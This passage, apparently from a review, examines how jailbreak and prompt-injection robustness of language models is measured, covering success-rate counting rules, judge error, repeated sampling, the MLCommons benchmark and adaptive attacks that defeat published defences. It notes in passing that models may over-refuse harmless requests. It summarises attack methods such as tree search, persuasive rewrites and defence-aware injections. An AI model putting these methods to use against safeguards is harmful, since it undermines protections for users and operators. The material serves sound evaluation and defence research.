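Some inputs should not count as attacks even if they produce harmful output. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful paragraph and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues see no general standard for which prompts are valid attacks.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tries to bring back a measure based on small changes. For a system that makes a discrete decision, let R be the expected probability that the decision stays the same after a small change to the input. Maloyan proves that the system's vulnerability is at most 1 − R, so a system with R = 0.9 has a vulnerability of at most 10%. The proof covers only localized edits. For jailbreaks that rewrite the whole prompt, Maloyan offers an empirical model without a guarantee.

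In place of the ball, a tester has to specify four things:

1. a set of harmful goals, usually written as plain requests;
2. a way of attacking, which turns each request into one or more prompts;
3. a judge that decides whether a response is a success;
4. a rule for counting, which turns the judge's verdicts into one rate.

The same test results can give very different attack success rates, depending on whether the tester counts successful attempts or goals reached. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 100 goals, and 100 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The success rate per goal is also 5% if the successes all fall on the same five goals, but it is 100% if each goal has one success.

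### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use measurement theory from the social sciences to determine when a difference between two attack success rates is meaningful. They distinguish the estimand, the quantity a tester wants to know, from the estimate, the number the test produces. For a jailbreak, the estimand is the probability that an attacker, under stated conditions, achieves a goal drawn from the population of interest, with success judged by the true criterion of harm. The estimate comes from a particular list of requests and a particular judge.

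A comparison of two attack success rates must meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition no matter how many patients it had. Measurement validity requires that each rate measures its estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the first condition to a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The study's own method, generation exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The other method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The study reported success rates of 89% for generation exploitation and 31% for GCG.

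Generation exploitation sampled 392 responses for each goal, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG searched for 500 steps and then had one try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the two success rates are almost no evidence of which method is better. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries as well, using strings from the intermediate steps of its search.

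To find out what the settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to every request at every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes word choice more random). However, the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero. Repeated sampling makes at least one success likely even when the chance per response is small.

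This suggests comparing any elaborate jailbreak with a simple baseline, sending the plain request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. But many of the jailbreaks may have worked no better than repeating the plain request. This was not apparent in the original comparison because it tried each plain request only once, which produced a baseline of 31%.

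Both Llama 2 models date from 2023, so their rates are now only of historical interest. The counting problem remains, because researchers still calculate "attack success rate" by several different rules. In an invented test with ten goals and three attack templates, template A reaches goals 1 to 5, B reaches goals 4 to 7, and C reaches only goal 8.

| Counting rule | Rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
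| Share of all attempts | 33% | An attacker who picks a template at random |
| Best single template | 50% | An attacker who knows the best template and uses only that |
| At least one template works | 80% | An attacker who tries everything |
| Every template works | 0% | Goals that fall to any of the three |

Two well-known jailbreak papers report a "Top-1" rate but define it differently. In one, it is the success rate of the best single template, and in the other, it is the share of goals with at least one success. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) shows, for two real families of attack, that the best single setting fails on goals where other settings succeed. A developer who patches a model against the best setting may therefore leave it vulnerable to the other settings on those goals.

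*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counts a goal as achieved only if all k attempts succeed. The measured success rate therefore falls as k grows. A goal with a 90% chance of success per attempt counts only 35% of the time at k = 10. This rule is useful for measuring how reliable an attack is, but it is the wrong one for a developer who worries about a single harmful answer.

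### How success grows with attempts

Success within k attempts is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in k tries. It depends on how the chance of success per attempt is distributed across the goals. If goal i has a chance pᵢ per attempt and the attempts are independent, the attacker reaches it within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expected success rate is the average of this probability over all goals.

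On an evenly weak model, every attack goal might have a 1% chance of success per attempt, while on a patchy model, a tenth of the goals might have a 10% chance and the rest none. A test with one attempt per goal would give an expected success rate of 1% for both.

| Attempts per goal | Evenly weak model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

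An attacker with 100 tries reaches six times as many goals on the evenly weak model. The tester has to try the same goals repeatedly to detect this difference, because no number of extra goals in a one-attempt test would reveal it.

Running thousands of attempts per goal is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the rate at a large number of attempts from a small one. They assume that the chances pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. A goal survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives, for large N,

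share of goals reached ≈ 1 − C × N⁻ᵃ,

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. The parameter a describes the hardest goals. When many goals have a chance close to zero, a is small and the rate climbs slowly. A tester who has measured the rate after n attempts can remove C from the formula:

rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)ᵃ.

If 100 attempts reach 60% of the goals and a is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts should reach 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

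Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 goals from HarmBench, using three attacks, two judges and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, which treats each goal's observed share of successes as its true chance, had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimates success on hard goals because it treats any goal with no successes in the first 100 attempts as impossible. A goal with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% probability of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99% probability of at least one in 1,000.

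Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization did worse on one attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The random attack had overtaken the trained model by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 it had reached 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained model.

One weakness of the extrapolation is that a beta distribution never gives a goal a success chance of exactly zero. The predicted rate therefore always approaches 100% as attempts increase, even for the patchy model above, whose actual rate would stop at 10%. No finite number of failures can distinguish an impossible goal from a very hard one, so a prediction far beyond the measured range is partly an assumption.

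The arithmetic also requires attempts that differ. A model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so 100 such attempts provide little more information than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes this problem in one of its own experiments, where the prompt was fixed and the 100 responses varied only because of how the server happened to group its computations. Its remedy is to divide the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. A ratio near 1 indicates that the attempts differed.

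### Errors by the judge and in the goals

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so most studies use a program or another language model as the judge. Let t be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

expected rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t).

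In their example, an attack succeeds on half the goals against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system (0.38 + 0.08), but recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the second (0.45 + 0.15). The judge's errors cause the entire 14-point difference, and reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal this.

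A tester who knows both error rates for each system can solve the formula for t:

t = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for one system and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the other. But few studies report the error rates separately for each model, and there is good reason to expect them to differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a harmless style of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

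False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge detects 90% of those but wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, the measured success rate is about 6%. Most of the measured successes are then false alarms, and a defence that eliminated every real success would lower the measured rate by less than one percentage point.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the responses that people considered harmful, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. It therefore counted about 17% more successes than people did. Three general chat models raised fewer false alarms but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. The least sensitive one would have counted less than a tenth as many successes as the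 human reviewers.

Repeated attempts make false alarms worse. Suppose a model always refuses, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals. With 100 attempts per goal, the judge will report at least one success on 63% of the goals, the same as for the evenly weak model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents evidence that this happens in practice. Its human reviewers labelled 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal, had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's false alarms.

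The title refers to a second finding, that automated judges did little better than chance on these responses. But the reviewers labelled only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that are easy to judge. The finding therefore applies to doubtful cases, not to all responses. It still matters for success rates, because every reported success comes from the flagged group. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, since on some goals they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Collecting several flagged responses per goal, instead of stopping at the first, helped more.

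Judges can also favour a particular defence. Rando and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that runs the tester's own judge on every response and blocks whatever the judge flags. This system would score perfectly and still release every harmful response that the judge misses.

An accurate judge does not help if the requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests from the comparison by Chu and colleagues and found one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they considered one a clear violation of the OpenAI policy on which the category was based, seven borderline and two clearly permitted. Many of the ten were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, and lacked the details it would need to do it. A high success rate on such a list may show only that the model answers reasonable questions.

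### What zero successes show

The earlier calculation for 300 failed attack emails works for any number n of independent attacks. If none of them succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the number of clean trials needed at 29 for a rate below 10% and 2,995 for one below 0.1%.

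A tester who runs 720 attacks without a success can report an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate, provided that the runs are independent. If the runs were instead 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and a scenario that fails once almost always fails again, the repeats add almost no information. The tester then has effectively 72 independent observations, and the bound is about 4%. If outcomes within a scenario are only partly related, the bound is between these two figures. Repeats still help to find scenarios that succeed occasionally, but they are not a substitute for testing more scenarios.

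Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a test with no harmful output should change someone's mind. If someone thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output on 1% or 0.5% of test prompts, a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench list, cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run cuts it only to 44%. For still rarer harms, adding prompts stops being practical. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of the higher rate.

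Kaur illustrates the value of a better attack with a hypothetical testing campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 passive prompts at the 0.1% rate to provide the same evidence. A campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models would provide no evidence either way, so a high attack success rate does not by itself make an attack a good test. In practice, nobody knows a campaign's success rates against safe and unsafe versions of a new model.

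### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

The most elaborate recent attempt to standardise all these choices comes from MLCommons, an organisation that develops benchmarks for AI systems. In October 2026 it published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark sends each harmful request to a system twice, once plainly and once inside a jailbreak, and reports the difference as the

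resilience gap = share of safe responses without attack − share of safe responses under attack.

A system that answers 95% of plain requests safely and 80% of attacked ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. This gap measures how much less safe the system is under attack, whereas an attack success rate also counts harmful requests that the system would have answered without an attack.

The test uses 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. MLCommons first ran about 12,000 candidate requests through 12 systems. It kept requests that at least two systems had answered unsafely, and preferred those that most systems had answered safely. Two reviewers then chose the final list. This selection leaves room for an attack to increase the rate of unsafe answers, but because of it, the rate without an attack does not estimate how often systems answer harmful requests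 in general.

MLCommons uses known attack techniques, each limited to one message, and keeps the exact set secret so that developers cannot train against it. It implemented 12 attacks but reports results for 11, because the judge could not handle the responses to one of them. None of the attacks adapts to the system under test.

The panel has eight open-weight models, which MLCommons chose by download counts, with at most one per company in each size class. The three smaller models, each with at most 31 billion parameters, are Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

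Across all eight, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. This average describes hardly any of the systems. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. (The smaller models' figure may be slightly too high, because MLCommons had used Qwen 2.5 7B to generate one attack and to tune others.)

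Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps and cannot yet choose between them. A model may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. It may fail to understand a disguised request, or the judge may fail to understand a disguised answer. Only the first would be a security property, and it could also lead the model to refuse harmless requests in an unusual format.

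| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Failure rates rose most under attack for the hazards that models had refused most reliably when asked plainly. Under attack, the rates for all 11 hazards were between 14.78% and 22.66%, so good behaviour on plain requests was a poor guide to behaviour under attack. The rates without attack are based on only 192 responses per hazard (24 requests to each of eight systems), so a rate of 1.56% represents three responses.

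Success rates varied more by type of attack than by hazard. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for the answer inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. These rates count individual responses. An attacker who tried every technique on each request would probably succeed on far more than 18.65% of requests, but Maple and colleagues do not publish that figure.

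The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Putting these published error rates into the judge-error formula cannot correct the benchmark's results, because the rates do not apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses should report a rate of at least 37.9% even if every response were safe, yet the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled set came from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 systems, and may have contained a larger share of difficult responses.

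Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise and put more trust in relative grades, which compare each system's unsafe rate with that of a fixed reference system. A system is graded "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference rate and "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference rate. This comparison cancels errors that affect all systems equally, but not errors that vary between systems, as in the example of 46% and 60%. For the same reason, the new average does not show progress over the 19.8-point gap in the 2025 version, which used different systems, requests, attacks and judges.

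### Whether the problem can be defined

Rando and colleagues argue that difficulties like these are signs of a shift in research on attacks and defences, from problems that were hard but well defined to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Defending against small changes to images remains unsolved after ten years, even though researchers agree on how large the changes may be and what counts as an error.

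Jailbreaks lack both kinds of agreement, which also hampers the search for solutions. Gradients are less useful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels, so testers cannot easily automate a strong attack. A certificate needs a bounded set of inputs to cover. Even the cost of a defence is hard to state, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe and useless, and no single accuracy figure captures usefulness across every task. Commercial models add a practical obstacle, since companies update them without notice and a result may describe a version that no longer exists. (MLCommons tested only open-weight models partly to keep control of its data.)

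Rando and colleagues also describe opposing views. Some researchers think the field looks messier because it now studies real security problems instead of toy ones. Others consider jailbreaks simpler in principle than adversarial images, because the defender only has to prevent certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier must still pick the right answer from many. A third group would accept systems that make successful attacks unlikely but not impossible.

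The evidence from 2026 supports the complaint about evaluation more than the pessimism about definition. Unequal numbers of attempts, repeated scenarios and uneven judges distort published rates, but testers can fix each of these problems with more careful design and better human labels. It is less certain that people can agree on what counts as harm. In the MLCommons study, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 on the final verdict, but only 0.54 on whether a response treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave real help.

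Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether a study is meant to assess real-world security or to advance scientific understanding. A security study can be valuable without a precise definition of harm, as long as the potential harm is clear and immediate. A scientific study should choose a narrower problem with a formal criterion of success, even if no real attacker would care about that problem.

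## Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A test with an accurate judge and a fair counting rule can still mislead badly if its attacks ignore the defence. A fixed test uses attacks collected without knowledge of the defence under test, such as a public list of old jailbreaks. A transferred attack is developed against one model and then tried on another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies how a particular defence works, or observes how it responds, and designs or adjusts the input to beat it.

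The adaptive gap is the difference in measured robustness between a fixed test and an adaptive one. If attacks from a list reach 3% of goals and an adaptive attacker reaches 60% of the same goals, the gap is 57 percentage points. Published comparisons often give the adaptive attacker many more attempts, and the extra attempts alone then account for part of the gap. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap as a standard measure for AI controllers that steer simulated robots from camera images. Compressing or smoothing the images, or adding noise to them, gave little protection once the attacker accounted for those steps.

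### How a weak defence passes a test

The simplest way for a defence to pass a fixed test is to recognise the attacks in it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores change. Standard attacks leave traces that this detector can find. Those that look for the smallest successful change stop just across the boundary between two classes, where a little noise often flips the answer, while those that maximise the loss go far past the boundary and make the classifier abnormally confident. In its inventors' tests, the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the classifier's scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class and stayed stable under noise. The classifier got every altered image wrong,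 and the detector caught none of them.

A defence can also make the attacker's search fail while leaving the weakness in place. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds each pixel value slightly before classification. A tiny change to the input now usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.

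*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect and examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, produced by steps like the rounding above, by randomness, or by chains of computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and the claims made for it held up.

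Athalye and colleagues also list signs of a failed search, which readers can look for in any published evaluation. One sign is that a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, or that an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. The search is also suspect if success does not rise with the budget, or does not reach 100% when the attacker may change the image without limit.

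By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences and bypassed them all using only known techniques. Many inventors had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence.

In the most extreme case, accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The defended network kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, which made its loss jump unpredictably. Tramèr and colleagues found a usable direction for the attack by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image. The defense's inventors had relied on transferred attacks. Even the best of these usually succeed less than half the time, so the original test was unlikely to disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

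No single method would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AI agents have since weakened that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, reached a 75% success rate against 24 image defences whose code was deliberately simple. It had more trouble with real-world defences.

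### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of these add instructions to the prompt, while others retrain the model on known attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or run a hidden check that should fail when instructions have been injected. Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

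Every attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored the system's reactions, and used the most promising texts to write new ones. In the automated versions, a gradient search or a language model proposed the texts. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in a prize contest.

The table gives results for 80 prompt-injection scenarios from AgentDojo. The fixed test uses one standard attack template, while the adaptive search sends up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

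| Defence | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Gemini, fixed | Gemini, adaptive | Gemini, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 0% | 89% | 58% |

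With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed test gives an attack success rate of 0% in every row, including the one with no defence. A developer could add any of these defences to that model and report a perfect score that the model would have had without it. Under adaptive attack, the results differ by defence. Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special symbols, cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% but did almost nothing for Gemini. PIGuard, a filter, gave Gemini the most protection, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks.

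The gaps in the table reflect both adaptation to the defences and the large number of queries the search could send. A test of MELON shows more directly how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same action appears in both runs. On the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, a search given no information about MELON reached 76%, while one given a full description reached 95% by writing instructions that took effect only in the first run.

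People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people because it combines the results of hundreds of contestants but includes only one run of the search. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

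Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because an injected instruction cannot change that plan. These systems suit fewer tasks, but the 12 failures are not evidence against them.

### What an attacker learns from failed attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much an attacker gains over successive rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another, and copies of themselves, in 21 simulated tasks such as assessing a supplier or answering support tickets. The attacker won if the defender broke a stated rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and a record of all of them, while the defender started each round afresh. Each of the nine pairings played each task five times, for a total of 945 contests.

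| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The overall success rate was still rising at round 15. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, which they have since revised.)

Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three tasks to separate the effect of learning from that of repetition. Every attacker had 15 attempts, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none of 36. The design also favours the attacker in one respect, because the defender does not remember earlier rounds, while real systems sometimes keep a conversation's history. On three tasks with an Opus attacker, letting the defender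 remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%.

Jain and colleagues then replayed 62 successful sequences of attack messages unchanged, which turned adaptive attacks into a fixed test. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against their original target but in only 12% against the other two models. A list of attacks that worked on one model can therefore make another look far more secure than it is. Transfer also depended on direction. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

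### Refusing to engage and resisting attack

Jailbreaks of more recent models show a similar contrast between fixed and adaptive tests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed templates, such as encodings and stock role-plays, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. A tree search, in which an attacking model writes several prompts, keeps the most promising and refines them, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5.

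Franco also calculated success rates using only the attempts where the model returned any text. The table includes the later Fable 5.1 and a second attack, in which the attacking model rewrites the request as a single persuasive message without seeing any reply.

| Model | Attempts with a reply | Search, all attempts | Search, with a reply | Persuasion, all attempts | Persuasion, with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
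| Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 56.1% | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 76.4% | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Fable 5 returned no response to almost half the attempts. When it did respond, tree search succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's apparent advantage under tree search came from the missing responses. Against persuasion, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 whether or not attempts without a response are counted.

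Of the two columns for each attack, the rate over all attempts is the better measure of security, because a refusal is a failure for the attacker whatever its cause. The rate among replies is an uncertain guide to what might happen if the developer made the model less quick to refuse, because each model replied to a different set of prompts, and those it declined may have been the more dangerous ones.

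Across both attacks, the success rate rose from 2.7% for Fable 5 to 8.2% for the later release, Fable 5.1, compared with 5.8% for Opus 4.8. Some of the rise may be due to the newer attacking model that Franco used against Fable 5.1. But a stronger attacker would not explain why tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often as before (5.5%, down from 10.2%). Fable 5.1 seems to have become stronger in some areas and weaker in others. Franco did not run the fixed templates against it, so its adaptive gap is unknown.

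Learning from refusals may matter less here than in the contests run by Jain and colleagues, where first-round attacks almost never worked. The persuasive message uses no feedback, yet it did nearly as well as the search against Fable 5.1. About half the search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step. Much of the advantage over fixed templates may come simply from writing a new prompt for each request.

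### Whether only adaptive tests count

Nasr and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test behind it. Their case rests on three premises:

1. A defence is only as good as its performance against the strongest attacker that the threat model allows.
2. That attacker can study the defence, or its effects, before choosing an attack.
3. Results against attacks that ignore the defence do not predict results against attacks designed for it.

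If all three hold, a good score on a fixed test is almost no evidence of security.

Many owners, though, care less about the strongest possible attacker than about the ones they face, who may have less skill and money than a team of researchers. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power and do not consider how hard a defence is to break, but they accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. Suppose a service receives 10,000 attacks a month, of which 9,900 are copied from public lists and 100 are adaptive. A filter that stops 99% of the copied attacks and 10% of the adaptive ones lets through 99 + 90 = 189. The fixed test predicts the filter's overall benefit quite well. But nearly half of the attacks that get through are adaptive, though these make up only 1% of the total, and the people behind them may intend the most harm. They can also publish what works, and the next month's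 copied attacks will then include it.

An operator can restrict how much an attacker studies the defence by hiding details, limiting attempts and closing suspicious accounts. Attackers without a record of earlier rounds won none of 36 contests, which suggests that cutting off feedback could help a great deal. Secrecy alone is weaker protection, since the search run without any knowledge of MELON still reached a 76% success rate.

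The history strongly supports the third premise. In 2018, adaptive attacks broke seven of nine defences at least partly, and they broke 13 of 13 in 2020 and 12 of 12 in 2025. These are not random samples, since researchers may choose defences they expect to break. But selection cannot explain all of these results, because the nine from 2018 were the defences at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and Tramèr and colleagues report every defence they initially selected.

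Adaptive tests also have a serious weakness, because their results depend on the attacker. In the ICML benchmark, the success rate against Opus 4.6 was 14.3% with Opus as the attacker, 6.7% with Gemini and 2.9% with GPT-5.4. A company that used only GPT-5.4 would have reported a fifth of the rate that Opus achieved. Some attacking models also refuse to write certain attacks. Results may be hard to reproduce too, since even exact replays against the same model failed a third of the time.

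Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are good at detecting regressions. If a new version of a model fails on attacks that the old version resisted, the developer learns that something has gone wrong and where. For example, a test without feedback can catch a change like the rise in persuasion's success rate from 0.4% to 7.6% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fixed tests are therefore still worth running, even though the argument rules out using them as evidence that a system is secure.

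### Attacker effort as a measure

When attackers eventually break every system, success rates near 100% no longer distinguish a good defence from a poor one, and the effort an attacker needs may be more informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes two models, released six months apart, for which the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse differed 40-fold. The testers still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried.

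In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies reports that the time needed to get round safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The gains were narrow. For one model, experts needed about 5 hours to get round the safeguards on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the progress to effort and investment by developers, for instance in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations.

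The hours of expert work needed to find a jailbreak can deter attackers, but only the first attacker has to do that work. At a hypothetical rate of £100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find costs £700, or 70p per person if the finder shares it with 1,000 people. Automation can also make expert hours the wrong measure of the effort an attack takes. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

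Counting queries avoids the question of how skilled the experts were, but the count has to include failures. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on GPT-5 Mini, the search found no successful attack within 800 queries in 53% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 25% without a defence. The median over all scenarios is therefore more than 800 queries with Spotlighting and less than 800 without. The reported medians, 73.5 queries with Spotlighting and 58 without, cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded, which makes Spotlighting look nearly useless.

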